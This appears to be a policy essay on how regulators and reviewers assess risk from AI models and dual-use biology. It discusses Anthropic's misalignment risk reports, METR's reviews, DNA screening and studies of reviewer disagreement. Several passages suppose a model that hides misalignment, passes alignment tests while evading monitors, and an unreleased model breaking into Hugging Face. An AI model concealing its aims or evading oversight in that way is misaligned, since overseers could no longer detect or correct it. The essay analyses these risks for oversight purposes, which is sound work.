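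Developers' risk reports take roughly this form. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for possible later obligations, and Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent one by METR. The exercise had grown considerably by August 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) ran to 186 pages. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims.

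| Claim | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed. |
| 2 | The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm. |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely. |
| 4 | Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that Anthropic has missed, will probably do little harm. |
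| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4. |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3. |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong. |
| 8 | The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low. |

Claims 1, 3 and 6 together address the worst case, a model that is generally misaligned without anyone knowing. Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. According to the report, two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely", so the "very" in claim 3 depends on combining all four. Claim 6 covers the possibility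 that claim 3 is wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that such misalignment exists and a 40% chance that it would get past the safeguards. The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%. But if claim 1 is false and the model is very good at hiding what it does, it could both behave well in the alignment tests and avoid the monitors. Both figures would then rise, perhaps to 10% and 80%, and the chance of both would be 8%, ten times as high. A reader who only counted the claims might think the two barriers were independent, when both depend heavily on claim 1.

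Anthropic acknowledges several limitations, including that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. A reviewer can use these to decide what to question, but a checklist would have had no place for them.

### What METR accepted

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

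If they are right, most of the support comes from something close to claim 1, and the elaborate argument about safeguards adds fairly little. In that case, a long document about setting and safeguards still depends, for now, mainly on what the model can do. The support will also weaken as models become more capable, even if every safeguard stays in place.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a developer's methods often miss danger, a conclusion of "low risk" is weak evidence of safety, even in a 186-page report with a great deal of information about the model. Suppose a developer would conclude "low risk" for 95% of safe models, but also for 60% of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio of that conclusion is 0.60 ÷ 0.95 = 0.63, so it would reduce a 10% chance of danger only to about 6.6%.

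METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it called several of the supporting claims weak and relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still accepted that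 this risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In all four reviews, METR accepted the conclusion but doubted part of the argument for it. A reviewer who graded only the documents might have stopped a safe model because its developer had run a poor survey, and might approve a dangerous model whose developer had written a better report. Reviewers of a written case therefore need other evidence, such as their own tests.

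Outside readers can check even less. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not redact their review, but it did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative in another project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

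### Questions about the setting that have factual answers

Much of a written case is judgement, but parts of it are facts that reviewers can ask for directly on a form. Under claim 5, for instance, Anthropic separates internal from external use and reversible from irreversible threats. The table contains questions based on these distinctions, and others about weights and monitoring.

| Question | What a reviewer can check |
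|---|---|
| Will anyone outside the organisation be able to download the model's weights? | The release plan and the permissions on stored copies |
| Who can run the system before release, and who can run it afterwards? | An access list for each version |
| Which of the system's actions does a monitor record, who reads the alerts, and how soon? | The record of a test in which staff triggered an alert on purpose |
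| If the system proves dangerous after release, what can you withdraw, within how many hours, and what will stay in other people's hands? | The result of a rehearsal |

Whether a project releases its model's weights largely determines whether it can later withdraw the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every user in June 2026 only because the model ran on servers it controlled.

Withdrawing a system doesn't undo all of its effects, however. If a model has explained to someone how to make a poison, that person keeps the explanation. The question therefore has to cover which effects would remain after withdrawal, as well as how fast the developer can act.

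Irreversibility doesn't by itself make a project dangerous either. A team that publishes the weights of a small spelling tutor can never take them back, but this is no cause for concern. Whether a release can be undone matters when the system might do serious harm, because it affects how much damage a mistaken approval would do. A team that wants to publish the weights of a hacking agent should have to make a much stronger case than a team that will run the same agent on its own servers.

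Systems that nobody plans to release also need review. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and Anthropic considers a misalignment catastrophe from external use unlikely compared with one from internal use. That is plausible, since a model working inside an AI company may have access to the company's code and computing power. A catastrophe from deliberate misuse is probably more likely with external use, because most attackers can reach a model only after its release. A form should ask about both settings and about the threat in each.

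The question about monitoring needs the most careful wording, because a yes may describe a monitor that doesn't work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the August report disclosed that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, discusses an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. During both episodes, a company with a large safety staff could have honestly answered yes to "Do you monitor the system?"

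A little arithmetic shows why a form should ask for times:

harm before shutdown = harm per day × (days to notice + days to stop)

If a faulty agent breaks into one network a day, and its developer takes two days to notice and one to stop it, the agent breaks into three networks. If the developer takes eleven months to notice, the agent breaks into more than 300. A faster off switch would hardly change that number, so the developer should first improve its chances of noticing.

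### Why two cases are hard to compare

An office that receives written cases from several developers also has to decide which one deserves its attention. The European Union's AI Office faces this problem with biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that existing requirements give developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report these risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats therefore differ. One developer might report how many beginners completed a laboratory task with its model's help, and another its model's score on a written test. Even if both reports were accurate, the office couldn't tell from them which model was more dangerous.

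GovAI also found that evaluations have largely focused on the standard version that developers offer to outside customers, and have less consistently covered other settings that could change the risk, such as trusted-access programmes for vetted users. This is a serious omission, because vetted users often get a version with fewer safeguards. A reviewer who read an evaluation of Claude Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, for instance, would learn little about what someone with a stolen Mythos account could do. A written case should cover every version that anyone will be able to use, including the one the developer's own staff use.

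Regulators also see little of how developers monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk, before or after release. GovAI recommends that developers report uplift in a standardised format, state how they will respond when a model reaches each capability threshold, and report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at misuse. These recommendations would bring back part of the form that the written case was meant to replace. That seems right for information an office has to compare across projects, such as uplift or the time needed to withdraw a model. Developers can still explain in prose how the safeguards work together.

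### What the reading costs

Suppose an office receives 1,000 projects a year, each with a 20-page case, and a reviewer needs three minutes a page. Reading every case once would take 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks, not counting time to check claims or write replies. If the office asked for a case only from the 29 projects that the narrower question in the earlier example flagged, the reading would take 29 hours. Stanford saves time in a similar way by reviewing only the proposals that its funder already wants to support. Even so, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reports administrative challenges in setting up the process and has changed it since 2020.

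A harder problem is the answer that reads well but has no substance. Bernstein and colleagues cite earlier research warning that internal compliance structures can become window dressing. With a language model, an applicant can now produce a fluent page about risks and mitigations in a minute without having thought about either. Reviewers should therefore treat good prose, which was already weak evidence of effort, as hardly any evidence.

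Reviewers can catch some of these answers by asking whether each sentence would also fit a very different project. "We take misuse seriously and will monitor the system closely" would fit the spelling tutor as well as the hacking agent, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. "The agent can reach only the 12 test machines listed below, and an engineer must approve each attack" would make no sense for the tutor, and a reviewer can check it against the network settings and the approval log.

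## The view that questions about single projects cannot do the job

Even a fully accurate written case describes one project at one moment. After a reviewer approves the project, another company may adapt its model for a purpose nobody mentioned, or an attacker may combine its results with those of a dozen other approved projects. Some critics therefore think offices should put less effort into reviewing projects and would prefer rules for particular uses, decisions about whole lines of research, or checks on the things an attacker has to buy.

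### Rules for uses instead of models

The law rarely blames the maker of a general-purpose product with many lawful uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of telephone makers, whom nobody holds liable for crimes that people organise over the phone. Liability usually depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the harm. A company that builds a tenant-scoring system knows how landlords will use it, while the developer of a large language model can foresee few of its eventual uses.

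Testing has the same problem. Wang and colleagues say a sound evaluation is targeted (it measures the job the system was built for), well scoped (it covers the intended uses) and reproducible (other evaluators get the same result). Evaluators of a general-purpose model can't easily meet these standards, partly because a different prompt or further training can change how the model behaves on what looks like the same task. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have made developers assess, before making a model public, whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm". They argue that the answer depends on users, design choices and the organisations that adopt the model, none of which the developer can examine at that stage.

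Rules about a technology also encourage people to switch technologies without reducing the danger. European law on genetically modified crops applies to plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which can give a crop the same commercial traits and may be as risky or riskier. Applicants can likewise avoid a review question about a particular technique by switching to another that may be just as dangerous.

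Wang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Regulators should generally write rules for what a system is used for and what it causes, whatever technology it contains.
- They should use technical properties, such as the amount of computing, only as a last resort.
- They should examine the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps from someone's intention to the harm, and strengthen the barriers along it.

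For a biological weapon, the chain runs from an intention to an idea, to data such as a genome, to a live organism, to culturing and testing, and then to release. Regulators would list what each step requires, identify which existing rules rely on those requirements, and ask how AI might weaken those rules. AI could merge several steps into one, find a route that avoids controlled materials, or make the work faster and cheaper.

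Rules for uses suit harms such as housing discrimination, because the landlord knows things that the model's developer doesn't. But someone still has to find out that the landlord is using a chatbot to rank applicants. The question "Will the system's output affect who gets a home, a job or a loan?" would separate that use from writing children's stories. It is an ordinary review question, put to the landlord instead of the developer. The EU AI Act already depends on such answers, since a company that changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's legal duties. These questions don't help with attackers, who won't answer them.

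### Decisions that nobody can take back

A rule about uses often takes effect after the harm has begun, when a regulator finds the use and orders someone to stop it, which works only if someone can. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, explains that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. Hedlin also cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Regulators who wait to see how people misuse a closed model may therefore have about half a year before an open model can be misused in the same way.

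So someone has to decide about publication beforehand, when the project is the only thing to examine. Deciding beforehand doesn't require banning open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls such a ban a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt the models' developers from duties to reduce risk.

Wang and colleagues leave room for such decisions. They accept that relying on remedies after the event may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible harm, and they don't want to excuse developers, who are few in number and keep a good deal of control over the systems they release. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties if three conditions hold:

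1. Rules about uses are impossible or impractical.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Publishing the weights of a strong hacking agent probably meets the first two conditions, because a regulator can't supervise an anonymous downloader abroad and the damage could be severe. Whether it meets the third depends on how much defenders would lose if the weights stayed private. Publishing the weights of a spelling tutor fails the second condition. These conditions would work as a short screen for proposed releases. The remaining dispute is over how many projects should have to go through it, and the critics have a good case that few should.

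### Harm that builds up across projects

In 2005 scientists published the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and then a reconstruction of the virus. The journals judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Rappert points out that these papers came at the end of a long line of funded and published research, which funders could have examined years earlier. A reviewer in 2005 could ask only about the final papers in that line.

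Late review also puts the reviewers in an awkward position. After the bird-flu experiments of 2011, the American advisory board recommended publishing both papers without certain details. In March 2012 it reversed itself, citing new information, with a vote of 12 to 6 on one of the papers. One member complained in a leaked letter that the board had focused more on finding a way out of a difficult situation than on weighing risks and benefits.

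Rappert would have funders ask which lines of research to support, a choice they already make because they can't pay for everything. He also argues that reviewing single experiments draws attention to the newest and most sophisticated work, which few others can repeat, when the larger danger may lie in what is becoming widely accessible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, similarly predicts that terrorists will probably rely on commercial and open AI tools, and that the result is likely to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

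Reviewers can't solve this problem by fixing the baseline, although that does prevent the baseline drift caused by comparing each model with the last. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Ten separate projects then each raise the chance of completing a different step to 80%.

| Projects finished | Chance that the whole attack succeeds | Added by the latest project |
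|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.06 points |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.4 points |
| 8 | 4.2% | 1.6 points |
| 9 | 6.7% | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 10.7% | 4.0 points |

Each of the ten projects adds 0.06 points when measured alone against the original world, so a reviewer would approve them all. Together they add 10.6 points. If reviewers measure against the current world and allow two points, they approve the first eight and stop the ninth, even though the ninth team did nothing more than the first.

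Rappert is right, then, that reviewers cannot see some harms by reading a single project's file. But reviewing whole lines of research also has problems. A funder that closes a line loses its harmless projects too, and with AI the ten projects may belong to ten companies with no common funder. The funder also still needs to ask questions, such as what the line could produce and who could use it.

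A decision about one project can matter a great deal if the project concerns a step that still stops attackers. In 2013 researchers described a new type of botulinum toxin for which no effective treatment existed. They consulted federal agencies, and the journal agreed to publish the paper but withhold the genetic sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin. In the example above, if one step kept a 1% chance of success while the other nine rose to 80%, the attack would succeed only about 0.13% of the time (0.8⁹ × 0.01). A form could therefore ask, "Which of the steps on the attached list, if any, would this project make easier for someone without specialist training?" Experts would have to write the list once for each field and mark the steps that hold attackers back. This would give the reviewer some of the information that a single application leaves out.

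### Watching what an attacker has to buy

If all the other steps depend on one step, guarding that step may take less work than reviewing every project that involves it. For many biological weapons, that step is obtaining DNA. Descriptions of a harmless protein-design project and a dangerous one may read alike, but an order for a known pathogen's genes looks different from most other orders. DNA suppliers also get orders from people who have no grant and whose projects would never be reviewed.

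This check took a long time to become a requirement. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 showed the danger, and by the mid-2000s private organisations had developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy with verification and penalties. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop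 machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The policy has large gaps. It takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker who splits an order among suppliers could keep every fragment below the length limit, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the rules don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Some of these gaps may narrow. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers, and NTI wants Congress to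 cover every supplier.

Large amounts of computing are a much weaker control point, because a big order of chips looks the same whether the buyer will train a translation system or a hacking agent. Buyers can also get around chip controls, and the US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China does so through the cloud.

Controls could also apply to the services through which people use a model. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* stresses cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access are often best placed to act. These firms can watch for customers who begin attacking networks, which is impossible with a form completed before release. This kind of control no longer works once users can download the model.

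Khawam maintains that export controls can still work after a model's weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. How much this helps depends on the threat. Someone who uses an open model to design a pathogen still needs materials and a laboratory, while someone who uses one to break into a company's network may need only a computer and an internet connection. Project review therefore matters most for harms that no supplier will have a later chance to stop. The form can include the question "To cause serious harm with this system, what would a user still have to buy or get permission for, and who checks?" For a pathogen-design model, the answer might be "synthetic DNA, checked by the supplier". For a downloadable hacking agent, it would be "nothing", which is a reason to examine that project more closely.

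### What would persuade the sceptics

The critics' complaints suggest what they should accept as proof that a project-level screen works. Rappert objects that data on how often reviews flag research, and what reviewers then decide, are fragmentary, which "stifles learning from experience". He also warns that people are reassured merely because a review procedure exists. An office would therefore have to publish how many projects it reviewed, flagged, changed and stopped, with reasons, since a low number of flags wouldn't be enough.

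The standards of Wang and colleagues would also require the office to show that its questions concern a named harm, cover the system as people will use it, and get the same answers from different evaluators. The office could respond to the accumulation argument by splitting one dangerous programme into ten harmless-looking applications and checking whether its reviewers connect them.

DNA screening offers a model for the rest. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will try to get test orders past screeners and suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set public targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and honest customers should still get DNA cheaply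 and easily. They also want attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers are weak. If one supplier in ten would miss a dangerous order, an attacker who chooses at random has a 10% chance on the first attempt, while one who knows which supplier is weak is almost certain to succeed. The same applies to review offices if applicants can choose among them.

A review office could also record, for each project it approves, which misuse it expects and which it has ruled out, then publish a year later how those forecasts compared with what happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, similarly ends with nine predictions that later events could disprove. Sceptics would have good reason to change their minds if the office's forecasts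 proved accurate and its screen had stopped projects that a DNA supplier or cloud company would have missed.

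## Do reviewers agree when asked the same question?

The earlier example of 1,000 projects assumed that every reviewer would answer the question about attacks on live networks correctly. If each reviewer instead misread one project in ten and gave the opposite answer, two reviewers would still agree on 82% of projects (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, would be only 0.17. The share of safe projects that get a yes would rise from 2% to nearly 12%, and the share of dangerous projects that do would fall from 90% to 82%. The likelihood ratio would drop from 44.6 to about 7, so a project that got a yes would have a 7% chance of being dangerous instead of 31%.

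Modest disagreement can therefore ruin a good question. Few researchers have measured how much reviewers disagree about the risk of misuse, and the most direct test comes from biology.

### Eighteen experts and four student projects

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 people with experience reviewing biological risks and 49 students to assess the same four past projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. A separate group of experts had helped find projects worrying enough to deserve a review.

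| Project | Intended use | Possible misuse | Experts who endorsed stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect vectors | Insects spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria | Spreading harmful viruses in the same way | 2 of 8 |
| Non-canonical amino acids | Proteins made from components that organisms don't normally use | Designing new toxins or evading DNA screening | None |
| Immune escape | A fungus that kills cockroaches more effectively | Making other pathogens deadlier | None |
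| Psilocybin | Bacteria that make a hallucinogen for medical research | Cheap production of an illegal drug | 1 of 8 |

Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project. They read four to eight pages condensed from the project team's safety form, then answered questions adapted from the US government's 2014 guidance on dual use research of concern (DURC). The questions covered what harm the work could do, how bad and how likely that harm was, and what benefits might outweigh it. After going through the official definition of DURC, the experts rated the overall risk from 1 to 5. They then considered eight possible measures, from extra training to stopping the project.

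On two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The spread was so wide that the average ratings of three projects were statistically indistinguishable. The experts disagreed with one another as much as the students did, although they knew far more about the subject. They were given the official definition of DURC and asked what percentage of current synthetic biology has the potential to meet it. Their answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

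On average, two experts who had assessed the same project agreed 60% of the time on whether to endorse a measure. That is barely better than chance. The average expert endorsed 2.43 of the eight measures, or 30%, and two people who each endorsed 30% at random would agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Experts agreed 81% of the time about the two most drastic measures, modifying the project and stopping it. But few experts endorsed either, so much of that agreement would also have occurred by chance.

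Answering the form's long list of guided questions about harm and likelihood made no measurable difference to the students' average ratings. They rated each project after reading about it and again after completing the form, and the averages were nearly identical. The form could still have helped some reviewers. Increases and decreases in individual students' ratings may have cancelled out, and the experts gave only one rating, so there is no before-and-after comparison for them.

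Reviewers may have disagreed partly because they understood the question differently. Students gave the psilocybin project an average risk of 3.50, while experts gave it 1.80. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. If so, a sentence in the instructions clarifying this could have removed much of the gap.

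The experiment probably makes reviewers look less consistent than they are in ordinary work. The projects were borderline cases, since the competition bans the most dangerous experiments and the selection left out the obviously harmless ones. Reviewers would presumably agree more often on a set that included both a road-salt study and a plan to enhance smallpox. The reviewers in the experiment also worked alone and couldn't question the teams, and several complained that they had too little information. But Greene and colleagues reduced four possible answers about each measure to a yes or no, which may have hidden some disagreement.

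### How much a panel helps

Institutions usually give a difficult case to a group, and the American policy of July 2026 requires at least five people. A group can pool its members' knowledge and smooth out their individual errors. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* cites the standard formula for the second effect, the Spearman–Brown formula. If one reviewer's rating has reliability r, the average of k independent ratings has reliability

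k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If a single reviewer's rating has a reliability of r = 0.3, the average of five reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 5r ÷ (1 + 4r) = 1.5 ÷ 2.2 = 0.68. This improvement depends on reviewers forming their opinions independently, which they can't do if they hear the chair's view first.

A small panel can also lack a minority view altogether. Two of the eight experts, or 25%, endorsed stopping the insect project. If that share held among experts generally, the chance that a random panel of five would contain none of them is

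(1 − 2/8)⁵ = 0.75⁵ = 23.7%

For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight favoured stopping, there is a 51.3% chance that a panel would include nobody who favoured stopping it. Greene and colleagues add that a group that starts out in agreement tends to grow more certain as it talks, so nobody may raise the missing objection. If two institutions each convened a panel on the insect project, there would be a 36% chance that only one panel included someone who favoured stopping it (2 × 0.237 × 0.763).

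These figures are illustrations more than estimates. With only eight experts, the true share who favoured stopping the insect project could plausibly be from 3% to 65%, which would put the chance of an unopposed panel from 85% down to under 1%. "Endorsed" also included experts who thought only that the team should seriously consider stopping.

Institutions also differ in which projects they send to reviewers. For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues surveyed American biosafety staff. They found that 52% of those at academic institutions said their workplace reviewed experiments that the DURC policy of the time didn't cover, compared with 28% of those at commercial firms.

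### One protocol, many committees

The best evidence on whole committees is older and comes from research ethics boards. When a study ran at several hospitals, each hospital's board often reviewed the same protocol separately, so researchers could compare the boards' decisions.

Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, compared English committees that had received the same application. The committees all used a template with ten headings, such as informed consent and the balance of risks and benefits.

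| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Chance that two committees agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 asked for changes or more information, 6 rejected it | 49% |
| Sleeping boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 asked for changes or more information, 5 rejected it | 61% |
| Blood transfusion practices for premature babies | 12 | 9 eventually approved, 3 rejected it | 59% |

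The last column can be calculated from the opinions. In the first study, for example, 102 of the 210 ordered pairs of committees gave the same opinion.

The committees' reasons differed even more than their decisions. Trace and Kolstoe measured what share of each committee's concerns were shared by more than half of the committees reviewing the same study. The averages were 23%, 35% and 32%. Even when a template tells reviewers which subjects to consider, two committees can raise entirely different concerns under "informed consent". Legal terms didn't always produce agreement either, since committees interpreted "storage" in the law on human tissue differently.

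In the first two exercises, the committees knew they were taking part in a comparison and couldn't put questions to the researchers, which may have led to more rejections. In the third, the committees believed they were conducting an ordinary review, and correspondence with the researchers turned most provisional opinions into approvals. The three committees that still refused all objected to enrolling babies by default, with parents able to opt out, a disagreement about values that more information would not have resolved.

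American boards have also disagreed about how thoroughly to review the same project. In 2008, *An HIV Prevention Protocol Reviewed at 15 National Sites* reported that 11 boards gave the protocol a full review, while 4 used a faster procedure. Thirteen of the boards raised 82 concerns in total, and the other two raised no substantial ones. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, from 2013, describes a hospital improvement study that 12 boards reviewed by the faster procedure and 2 reviewed in full, although all 14 approved it without revisions.

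Reviewers agree more on clear cases. Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* describes a multi-site study that every board judged to be of "minimal risk". However, the specialists in *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* disagreed about the same phrase when considering research that uses only existing databases. One remarked that some conservative institutions would see more than minimal risk where others would not. The wording seems to produce agreement only when a study is far from the threshold, but reviewers most need help with studies close to it.

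The United States now requires a single board to review most multi-site studies, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*. This saves researchers from contradictory demands, but it doesn't make the answer more reliable, and nobody sees what the other boards would have decided.

### The same model, asked three times

A language model can review thousands of files, so an office might hope to get consistent answers by giving it the form. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* with papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before journals review them. They searched 52,713 papers for the names of pathogens, toxins and techniques, which left 2,361. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of those and scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, three times,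 with the criteria in a different order each time. The screen flagged the 232 papers (23.2%) that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

The 23.2% is a share of papers that had already passed a keyword filter. If the remaining filtered papers were similar, the screen would flag about 1% of the whole collection (0.232 × 2,361 ÷ 52,713). That is more than 25 times the rate at which Nature's publisher identified dual-use potential in its submissions between 2005 and 2008. But the comparison can't show that the publisher missed anything, because the criteria concern the presence of sensitive content, so a vaccine study on a dangerous virus can qualify, and Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale check by human experts.

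To see whether the model agreed with itself, Sharma and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can also handle more than two sets of answers, and on a rating scale, it counts scores of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than scores of 1 and 2. By convention, researchers want an alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's alphas ran from 0.33 to just under 0.80, and about half of the criteria reached 0.67.

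Nine of the criteria are hard to interpret because their names change within the paper. For instance, the sixth is called "immune evasion" in the table of alphas, but the main chart and the definitions describe it as a change in which tissues a pathogen infects. The other eight, three about pandemic pathogens and five about technical detail, have consistent names. Results for six of these eight show the range for GPT-4.1 and for GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model that repeated the exercise.

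| What the model looked for | GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Details that would let others repeat a dangerous modification | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Deliberate enhancement of a pandemic pathogen | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Respiratory transmission of such a pathogen in mammals | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Details relevant to turning an agent into a weapon | 0.40 | 0.50 |
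| Ways to make or obtain an agent outside regulated channels | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The pathogen criterion got the most consistent answers, probably because an abstract nearly always names the organism. The two weakest criteria require the model to judge how useful a detail would be to an attacker, and abstracts seldom contain such details. These results only loosely support the idea that vague questions get inconsistent answers, because the criterion on respiratory transmission in mammals sounds concrete and still did rather badly. The two weakest criteria were also among five that Sharma and colleagues created for the study and had not validated, so their low scores may reflect hasty drafting more than the subject. Only 53 papers scored high enough on any of those five to be flagged, and alpha can be low for rare features even if the runs seldom differ.

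All of these figures compare repeated runs of one model, which is a much easier test than comparing two people, because three runs of GPT-4.1 have the same training and the same blind spots. Scores from the two different models agreed much less. GPT-4.1's reported average score on the filtered papers was 1.16, and GPT-OSS's was 0.19. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the higher average is hard to reconcile with the paper's own charts, in which most scores are zero. But an office that changed models could get a very different number of flags from the same form.

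### What the consistent questions have in common

Reviewers agree most when they can look up the answer. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three language models had a list of errors that the experimenters had planted in a paper, and judged whether a review had spotted them. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 or more. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.91 to 1.00 between models on whether a paper was in a language other than English. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), people and models applied a reporting checklist to 17 medical articles. They agreed completely on standard formatting items and less on complex points of method.

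Agreement falls when the answer depends on a word of degree or probability. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a workshop where 45 biosafety officers, scientists and administrators discussed the 2024 US policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), which the government has since replaced. They would have had to apply the policy, but they didn't know how to interpret "directly", "reasonably", "highly", "likely" or "minor modification". One predicted that two institutions would apply the same rules differently. Some participants wanted defined levels of confidence, like those intelligence agencies use, and several asked for real cases showing what the policy was meant to cover.

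Most of the failures in the other studies involve the same kind of wording. Answers to "has the potential to be DURC" ranged from 3% to 100%, and ethics specialists disagreed about whether database research was "minimal risk". Reviewers also answer inconsistently when a question's scope is unclear, as with the psilocybin project, or when they have to imagine an attacker whose skills and aims nobody has described. For an AI project, reviewers should agree more readily on "Can the agent send commands to any machine outside the test network?" than on "Could the agent plausibly contribute to significant harm?", because they can answer the first by checking the network settings.

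The evidence for this is only suggestive. None of these studies gave reviewers two wordings of the same question about the same project, so the factual questions may have been about easier matters. How a paper's language affects agreement is also weak evidence of how a description of an AI agent would affect it.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

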